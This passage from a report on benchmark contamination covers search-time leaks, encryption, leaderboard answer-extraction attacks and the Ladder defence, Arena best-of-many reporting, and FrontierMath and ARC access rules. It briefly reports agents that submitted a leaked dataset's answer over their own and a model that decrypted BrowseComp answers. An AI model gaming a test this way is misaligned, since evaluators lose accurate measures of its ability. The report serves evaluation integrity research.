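Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, point out that private leaderboards take money and time to run, and that many shut down. This helps to explain why OpenAI and others publish their benchmarks' answers. Across five datasets with private leaderboards, they found an average of 4.2 models per dataset for which researchers had cited the dataset but reported scores on its public validation set instead of submitting results. Researchers have used ZeroSCROLLS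 in the same way.

### How often agents find the answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI made the first systematic measurement of this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. The table shows the share of contaminated questions.

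| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Han and colleagues put the overall share of contaminated questions at about 3%, which is closer to the figure for HLE than to those for the other two benchmarks. In one case, an agent compared its answer with the dataset's, found that they differed and submitted the dataset's. On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was over 20 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest.

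The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, a whole HLE score would change by only about half a point, because the leak affected one question in 30. But the scores of leading models on HLE sometimes differ by only a point or two.

The detection method was crude. For HLE, the program looked for the letters "hle" in any Hugging Face address, so it would also have flagged a dataset with "athletes" in its address. More seriously, it missed every copy on other sites. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Those agents could still have found answers elsewhere.

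Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026) checked the content of retrieved pages as well as their addresses. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. A judge model decided whether each page contained direct evidence for the answer. On one benchmark that people had also checked in full, the judge found 83% of such leaks and had no false positives.

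| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found on a page | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

MedMCQA consists of old medical exam questions, which revision sites and forums have copied for years. On the MedMCQA questions where the search results included a suspicious site, the agent scored 97.5% when it found the answer and 84.4% when it found no leaked content. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks added about three points to the agent's overall MedMCQA score.

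Wang and colleagues state that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on HLE. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 HLE questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious site appeared in the search results (20.8%). The difference is weak evidence that leaks added four points, because the agent found the answer to only three questions, which could add at most two points, and any page on Hugging Face, GitHub or a flashcard service could count as a suspicious site. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions where no such site appeared than on the full set.

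The frequency of leaks also depends heavily on the agent. Tongyi found answers to 2.7% of the MedQA questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. A single contamination rate for MedQA could not describe both agents, which supports the proposal by Angulo and colleagues that testers record leaks found during a test alongside each score. They also want testers to be able to enter "unknown", which is often accurate.

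### Blocking sites and searching the past

Blocking the pages that contain the answers is the obvious remedy. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores on HLE and SimpleQA only slightly, far less than turning off search altogether. The rest of the benefit from search came from other sites, some of which may also have held leaked answers. A blocklist can contain only sites that somebody has thought of, and Anthropic had to extend its own after finding the BrowseComp leaks.

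A tester can instead limit the search to pages from before the benchmark's release. When Han and colleagues did this, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that newer pages, including copies and discussions of the questions, had helped. But date filters are unreliable because websites update old pages and many pages carry wrong dates. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the filters with questions about events that had since happened. With the filter set to a date before the event, at least one retrieved page directly gave the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The study recommends searching a saved copy of the web from a fixed date, which excludes later pages.

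A search benchmark may not measure search ability even with every leaked page removed. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models on BrowseComp without tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered up to 44.5% of the questions from memory, if a question counts as solved when any of four attempts was right. When the models could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all supporting documents, their average score was 6.2%, down from 26.1% without search. The models had apparently been using the web largely to check guesses, and abandoned correct guesses that they couldn't confirm.

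To test search separately from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although both sets took people about the same effort. Fresh questions therefore keep models from answering from memory, but only for a while, because later models can train on the same facts. Once someone posts the questions and answers online, a model can also find them by searching during a test.

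### Encryption and canary strings

Jacovi and colleagues proposed encrypting test data in 2023. The organiser puts the files in a password-protected archive, publishes the password beside it, and adds a licence that forbids distributing altered versions. Programs that collect web text for training usually take only readable text, so even this simple lock keeps the answers out. Anyone who wants the answers can still open the archive, but Jacovi and colleagues explicitly assume that developers want clean tests and won't cheat.

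That assumption did not hold when Anthropic tested a model on BrowseComp. Anthropic had no wish to cheat and reported the problem itself, but the model decrypted the answers. Encryption with a public password still protects against careless collection of training data, but it no longer protects a test when the model has web access and can do the decryption itself.

Canary strings fail more easily because they work only if every copy of a dataset includes the string and every developer filters for it. Han and colleagues found Hugging Face copies of benchmarks without the string, including copies of HLE and GPQA from which someone had removed it. The original versions of both benchmarks require users to request access, but one user with access can upload an open copy. Canary strings also have no effect during a test unless the tester has the search tool discard pages that contain them, and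 even then copies without the string would get through.

### Publishing a randomised key

Ishida and colleagues suggested in 2025 that organisers give each question several valid answers and publish only one of them, chosen at random. Even someone who can solve every question can't know which valid answer the organisers chose, so an honest solver's expected score has a limit. A score well above that limit indicates that the model has seen the published answers.

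For example, a question might be: "Multiply 7 by 8, then add either 1 or 2." Both 57 and 58 are valid, and the organiser tosses a coin and publishes 58. A solver who can multiply will match the key half the time. With k equally likely answers per question, the ceiling is 1/k, so two answers give 50%. If a model solves a share *a* of the questions and has seen the key for a share *f*, its expected score is

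S = f + (1 − f) × a / 2

A perfect solver that has seen no answers scores 50% on average. If it has seen the key for a fifth of the questions, it averages 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of a perfect solver's score without a leak is about 1.6 points, so 60% would be overwhelming evidence of a leak. On 100 questions, the standard deviation is five points, and 60% would be only suggestive.

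The method is much less sensitive for weaker models. A model that can solve 60% of the questions scores 30% without seeing the key, and its expected score would pass 50% only if it had seen the key for more than 28% of them. The method would also miss small leaks like the one on BrowseComp. Finding 11 of 1,266 answers would raise a perfect solver's expected score from 50% to 50.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

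Randomising also makes the score less precise. The tester has to double the model's score to estimate its true accuracy, which doubles the error. For a model that solves 80% of the questions, a randomised test needs six times as many questions to be as precise as an ordinary one. The 50% ceiling detects only leaks of the published key. An agent that finds "7 × 8 = 56" on a revision site still has to guess whether to add 1 or 2, so its score stays under 50% even though it did no arithmetic.

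### Data that models can use but not learn from

In their May 2026 position paper, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues proposed publishing test questions in a form that a model can answer but can't train on. The proposal relies on a difference between training and answering in transformers, the usual design for language models.

Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish each question only as numbers computed by a model, together with the correct answer in ordinary text. A model converts a question into lists of numbers, called keys and values, at each of its layers. It can then write its answer without the question's text, using these lists and one more, the state of the last token just before the final layer. A crawler that collected the file would have an answer without a readable question. Training requires the text itself, because the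 model predicts each token from the tokens before it.

Each model has its own internal numbers, so an organiser would prepare the questions with one widely used "anchor" model. Testers would translate the numbers for other models, using a mapping calculated from the two models' weights. This would be difficult with commercial models, whose weights outsiders don't have. The translation may also introduce errors, so a low score could mean either that the model failed or that it received a garbled question.

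Researchers have already recovered text from stored keys and values. Al-Lawati and colleagues reply that these attacks are much less effective on newer designs, and that adding noise could hinder them further. But a model that can use the stored keys and values to answer a question can probably also use them to repeat the question, so anyone with the anchor model might be able to recover the test by asking for it. File size is a smaller problem. For one 7-billion-weight model, the keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, which compression might reduce to 350 megabytes.

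The proposal suits benchmarks with a separate question and answer, such as MMLU. Al-Lawati and colleagues list GAIA among those that fit poorly, because an agent's input keeps changing as it searches and reads pages. An agent must also put the question into words to search for it, so the question would appear in readable form in its search queries and in the testers' records.

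## What repeated scoring reveals about hidden answers

A submission server can keep reference answers off the web, but it has to return scores that depend on them. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer changes one answer between two submissions. The score rises by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was. With 1,001 submissions, the developer could work out every answer this way without reading the questions.

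Rounding the scores to whole points would stop this, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster method that still works with rounded scores. With 1,000 questions, it can work even when each score is off by about three points.

### Voting with random guesses

Blum and Hardt studied Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Contestants download the test questions, upload answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle calculates these scores from only some of the hidden answers and uses the rest once, at the end, to choose the winners.

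Their attack on the leaderboard has three steps:

1. Submit *k* sets of random yes-or-no answers to the *n* questions.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept sets give.

This vote improves accuracy because each kept set is right slightly more than half the time. A random set of answers gets half the questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n questions, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions. The sets that score above half do so by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points, so each kept set has about a 51.3% chance of being right on any given question.

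One such set is almost worthless, but 100 submissions leave about 50 of them. On a typical question, about 25.6 of the 50 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 3.5 votes. The majority is then right about 57% of the time. As long as the result is not far above half, the general formula is approximately

accuracy = 1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n)

The developer can do better by also using the sets that score below half. Swapping every yes and no turns a set that scores 48% into one that scores 52%. With all 100 sets in the vote, the 0.23 in the formula becomes 0.32 and the accuracy reaches 60%. The table gives the expected scores on 1,000 questions.

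| Submissions | Best single random set | Vote of the sets above half | Vote of all sets, with the low ones reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 64% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 79% |

As submissions increase, picking the luckiest set of answers soon stops helping, but voting keeps improving the score. A developer needs about four times as many submissions to double the gain from voting.

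None of this improves the answers to other questions. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 random hidden answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The vote's leaderboard score rose well above 50%, but its score on the other 8,000 questions stayed near 50%.

The developer can choose all the random sets in advance. Acharya (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, notes that adapting each submission to earlier scores has a negligible effect on how much someone can overfit a test. The number of submissions matters much more, so limiting submissions helps. Making 100 submissions takes 50 days at GLUE's limit of two a day and almost 17 months at SuperGLUE's limit of six a month.

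More answer options also limit what repeated scoring reveals, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in theory and experiment. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to 1,000 questions with four options each. Choosing the most common answer to each question among the sets that scored above 25% would raise the score from 25% to only about 30%. This method would not work for summaries, because random text would score almost nothing.

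A score of 30%, or even 60%, is low for a test where good models score 90%. The attack is more dangerous when a developer starts from a good model and guesses only where that model's answers are uncertain. Feldman and colleagues tested methods that narrow down the answers in this way. A developer can also do something similar without meaning to cheat, by trying many small changes to a system and combining the ones that raised its score.

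### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to return less information. Their method, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the contestant's best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the server reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the server repeats the old best score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 72%, submissions that score 72.6% and 40% both get the reply "72%".

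This removes most of the information the voting attack needs, because the developer no longer learns which random sets scored slightly above half. Each improvement also makes the next one harder, so the number of improvements grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, and the developer has few useful sets to combine.

A fixed margin is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from the data. The margin is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best:

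margin = s / √n

Here *s* is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two submissions' results. For two unrelated sets of random answers to 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2.2 points. If the first set scores 50%, only about 8% of later random sets will beat it by enough to get a new score. Two versions of a good model usually fail on many of the same questions, which makes the margin smaller. If only one version is right on 50 of the 1,000 questions, and both are right or both are wrong on each of the others, the margin is about 0.7 points.

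For k submissions on a test of n questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the fixed-margin version of the Ladder, with a suitable margin, keeps the error in the best reported score to at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant chooses the submissions. Under ordinary scoring, the error can grow with √(k/n), so the Ladder's advantage is greatest when there are many submissions. For 100 submissions on a test of 1,000 questions, the Ladder's bound comes to about 0.23, or 23 percentage points, before any constant factor, which is too loose to be much use. The Ladder did much better than this in their simulated attack, where the remaining error was no larger than luck would be expected to produce from trying many random sets.

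Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The only change in the top ten of the final ranking was that the sixth and eighth entries swapped places. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, but the contest had shown little overfitting, so this test could not show that the Ladder prevents it.

Contestants can weaken the protection by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

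### Overfitting in real contests

The attack shows what a determined contestant could do. To find out what usually happens, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared each submission's leaderboard score with its final score, which was based on answers that Kaggle used only at the end. Contestants had no feedback on those answers, so a leaderboard score higher than the final one could be a sign of overfitting.

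Roelofs and colleagues found very little overfitting. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores usually rose together, and in most contests the average difference between them was within two points of zero. Even a contest with more than 35,000 submissions had no large gap. The researchers looked at the top 10% of entries separately because the best entries are the most likely to have overfitted. In a contest about insurance purchases, the leaderboard overstated the accuracy of these entries by only about one point.

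Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. Three of these had a public or final test set of 209 items or fewer. In the other two, the organisers had not divided the items at random, so the public and final sets could differ in ways unrelated to repeated scoring.

A stricter statistical check found more differences than chance would produce, especially among the top entries. This suggests mild overfitting, but many entries used the same software and probably made similar mistakes, which the check did not account for.

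*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a later study of a related problem, found more mixed results. It examined the overfitting that occurs when developers choose a model's settings based on measured performance, and found it in about 40% of tuning runs.

Blum and Hardt suggest that people overfit less than the theory allows because they may in effect be applying the Ladder themselves. Contestants do this if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best, and ignore small changes.

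Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their evidence doesn't settle this for language-model benchmarks. Kaggle already limits submissions, and its contestants know that their scores on a separate set of hidden answers will decide the prize, so they have little reason to overfit the leaderboard. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends this arrangement, in which organisers rank contestants only on items whose scores they have never reported. Benchmarks that rank models by the same scores they report, as GLUE did, lack this safeguard.

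Language-model benchmarks are also often small. Based on the accuracy contests, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. The ten ZeroSCROLLS tasks have fewer than 5,000 in total.

### Publishing only the best score

A developer can gain from repeated scoring without inferring any hidden answers, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena calculates each model's rating from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. It has no reference answers to infer, but luck still affects the ratings.

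Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of that year. Companies could withhold the ratings of versions they chose not to release. The published rating is the highest of the estimated ratings for all the versions tested, so its expected value is higher than that of a single version tested once.

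Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model. These received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly points out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise. If the reported margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The higher of two identical copies' ratings would then be about six points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 21 points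 too high.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated how testing more versions raises the best rating, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. In LMArena's own simulation, which used identical versions and real voting data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

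The simulations also measure different things. If one version is truly better, choosing it is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and the higher rating is deserved. Only the part of the rating gain that comes from luck misleads the public. LMArena's lower figure is the better estimate of that part for models with thousands of votes, but luck matters more for models with fewer.

On the Arena, this luck fades as people cast new votes on the released model. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. But on a benchmark with 500 fixed questions, a version that happened to suit them will get the same lucky score every time unless the organisers write new ones.

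Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every result, including those of private versions, and to let each developer test no more than about three versions at once. LMArena replies that any developer may test several versions, and that its policy has always been to publish only the released model's rating. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this response disappointing because it didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the worse ones. Publishing every result would let readers see how many versions a developer had tested and discount its top score accordingly, though luck would still affect that score.

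Repeated testing on the Arena also lets developers collect more of its prompts. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, the share they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then fine-tuned a model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the same source, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the Arena itself.

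### Whether hidden answers delay saturation

Even if nobody exploits the scores, a benchmark loses much of its use once the best models all score about the same. Keeping the answers private might be expected to delay this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such an effect in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions, on a test of *n* items:

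SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by an estimate of the uncertainty in that gap. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from an index of 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. The table shows five of their results.

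| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks, with regular updates | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

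On MATH500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The formula gives an uncertainty of 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The formula divides the variance by the square root of the number of questions, whereas the usual standard error divides it by the number itself, so the 500 questions in effect count as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual standard error, the uncertainty would be 0.7 points and the index would fall to 0.14, which they class as "low".

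They counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as having high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of items. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is more trustworthy for comparing benchmarks than for declaring any one saturated.

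Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that private test sets do not prevent saturation. But they classed only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied as private. Even if none of those four had been among the 29 that were saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, so the comparison could easily miss a large benefit from keeping test sets private.

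The classification adds to the uncertainty. The 60 benchmarks include GLUE, SuperGLUE, PIQA, QuALITY and FrontierMath, all of which withhold at least some test answers. At least one benchmark with hidden answers must therefore have been classified as public. This may be reasonable if developers report scores on a public validation set, but then the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of hiding test answers.

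A benchmark can soon stop being difficult even if its answers are private. On both GLUE and GAIA, the best entries passed the human score within three years of release.

### Age and size

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues then fitted a model that combined age, size, popularity, access, answer format and several other properties. Age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects, while whether a benchmark was public had no reliable effect. The model explained 88% of the variation in the index, but some of that may be overfitting, since it included so many properties and only 60 benchmarks.

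Part of the effect of test size comes from the index's formula. If the five best models kept the same scores on a version of MATH500 with 50,000 questions, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.42. The gap between the models would stay the same but be estimated more precisely. That precision is still useful for comparing models, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Older benchmarks may be more saturated because developers have had longer to train on similar tasks and tune their models against them, because their questions have had longer to spread, or because models have become more capable in the meantime. The study can't separate these causes. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that difficult questions may keep a benchmark useful for longer than secrecy does.

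### Saturation and mastery

A saturated benchmark can still be a good one. If models score 99% on a sound test of school arithmetic because they can do the arithmetic, the test has measured a real achievement, although it can no longer rank them. Akhtar and colleagues explicitly treat saturation as neutral for this reason.

Scores can also bunch together far below 100%. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although the leading models scored only about 79% on it. These models may share a weakness that later models will overcome, or some of the questions they missed may be faulty, as many were in SWE-bench Verified.

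A benchmark can also be invalid without being saturated. Suppose five models have the same ability and would each score 70%, but the answers have leaked into the training data of two of them, which score 85% and 80%. The index would fall and the benchmark would appear to separate the models well, but the differences would only reflect which models had been trained on the answers. Private references can prevent this kind of error even if they do nothing to delay saturation. To keep separating models, organisers also need new or harder questions, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend rotating hidden subsets of a test and deciding in advance when to revise or retire it.

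## Who may see a private test

Organisers who hide a test still have to decide who else may see it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems to which more than 60 mathematicians contributed. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A model answers with a short Python function that returns a number or formula, so a program can check the answer. Epoch has published only 12 problems, but OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has most of the others.

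### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch had the contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email their problems or write them in online editors. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most people concluded that the questions and answers would stay with Epoch.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Around the same time, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper, which thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. The LessWrong post, from January 2025, objected that many contributors hadn't known who was paying for their work or that OpenAI might have it.

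Epoch AI confirmed most of this in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had both the questions and the solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

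The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised in a comment on the LessWrong post and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible for o3 because OpenAI announced the model about six weeks after Epoch announced the benchmark. One contributor replied that even a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept to it, and developers often train on data without noticing.

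Several commenters worried more that a company with the questions and answers could test every small experimental model on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, which a promise not to train would not cover. If Epoch alone had the answers, it could limit this by restricting submissions, as GLUE and Kaggle did. OpenAI's statement rules out this use for o1 and o3, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

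### What the holdout set changed

Besiroglu's comment described the holdout set as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

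OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, on an early version with 180 problems, while Epoch's own tests used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the different problem sets as one possible reason why Epoch's results did not match OpenAI's. OpenAI may also have given its models more computation or better supporting software. It is therefore hard to settle the dispute over access from o3's score.

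Later models provide better evidence. Epoch divides the benchmark into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives that model's scores separately for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and problems whose solutions it lacked.

| Private problems | Number | What OpenAI had | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | Questions and solutions | 52% |
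| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Questions only | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 28 | Questions and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so access to the solutions may have given the model no advantage or a 20-point one. In Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems. So had an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 50% of them and 18% of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the earlier model's result as "no evidence of over-fitting".

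That is correct, but it's weak evidence that there was no overfitting. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier, which would hide any advantage OpenAI's models had on the rest. Epoch could check this by testing a model from a company that has never had the solutions. If that model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the two groups must differ in difficulty, and a fair comparison would have to allow for it.

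For the Tiers 1–3 holdout set, Epoch withholds only the solutions from OpenAI, so the company could still have mathematicians or a strong model solve the questions. In Tier 4 Epoch held back the questions too, but it has to send them to OpenAI to test OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's API kept timing out, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so all 48 private Tier 4 questions went to OpenAI's servers. Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers "for data security", which was possible only because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

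FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed in June. Of the original 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 removed, or 42% in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-5.4 Pro's overall scores of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 were records at the time, but they come from the uncorrected version and are not directly comparable with newer models' scores on the corrected problems.

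### Public, semi-private and private tasks in the ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first two, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The Foundation sorts its tasks by who may see them. The sizes in the table are for ARC-AGI-2 and come from the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

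| Set | Hidden tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | Everyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | 120 | The Foundation, and the companies whose models it tests | Ranking commercial models |
| Private | 120 | A small number of trusted people | Choosing the winners of a prize contest |

Contestants' programs run on the private set without internet access. As ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* explains, this rules out systems that call online models such as GPT or Claude. The Foundation therefore can't test the leading commercial models on its best-protected tasks, and uses the semi-private set for them.

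*ARC Prize Verified* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation protects this set. Companies must agree to delete the questions and replies after the test, a policy called zero data retention. The Foundation turns off web search because a model could put part of a task into a search query. Epoch has allowed web search in some FrontierMath tests because the problems are not online, but the queries could still reveal them. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that some leakage is possible despite its precautions, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

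The Foundation also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the semi-private score catches up with the public one, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap will also narrow when a model can solve nearly everything in both sets. The Foundation accepts an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two scores are within three points. With 120 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a legitimate submission could easily exceed that limit by chance.

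Like Epoch, the Foundation takes money from AI companies. It publishes its donors' names, gives donors no access to hidden tasks, and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about testing it. A panel of three academics reviews its methods, but not each result. OpenAI, by contrast, owned the FrontierMath problems and could decide who else saw them.

A developer can easily upset an arrangement based on zero retention. In June 2026 Anthropic began storing all requests to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it detect misuse. The new rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its hidden tasks. Anthropic had a legitimate reason for the change,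 but the Foundation could protect its tasks only by refusing to test. Anthropic later offered business customers an equivalent of zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

### Showing the questions or handing over the model

Companies usually let outsiders use their best models only through a website or an API. To test such a model, the tester has to send each question to the company's computers in readable form. The company may promise not to store the questions, but the tester can't see whether a copy has ended up in a log, or whether someone has later added that log to training data. Scale took this risk with its GSM1k questions.

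The tester could instead run the model on its own machines. This is easy with open models, whose weights anyone can download. But the weights of a leading commercial model cost a great deal to produce, and anyone who stole them could misuse the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside tester that has received such weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

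Another option is to run the model and the test on a machine that neither side can look into. Rajore and colleagues proposed using confidential computing and cryptography for private benchmarks in 2024. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud that uses secure enclaves, which are hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data it processes. Running benchmarks this way cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Nvidia's H100, a GPU with its own enclave, makes the approach far more practical.

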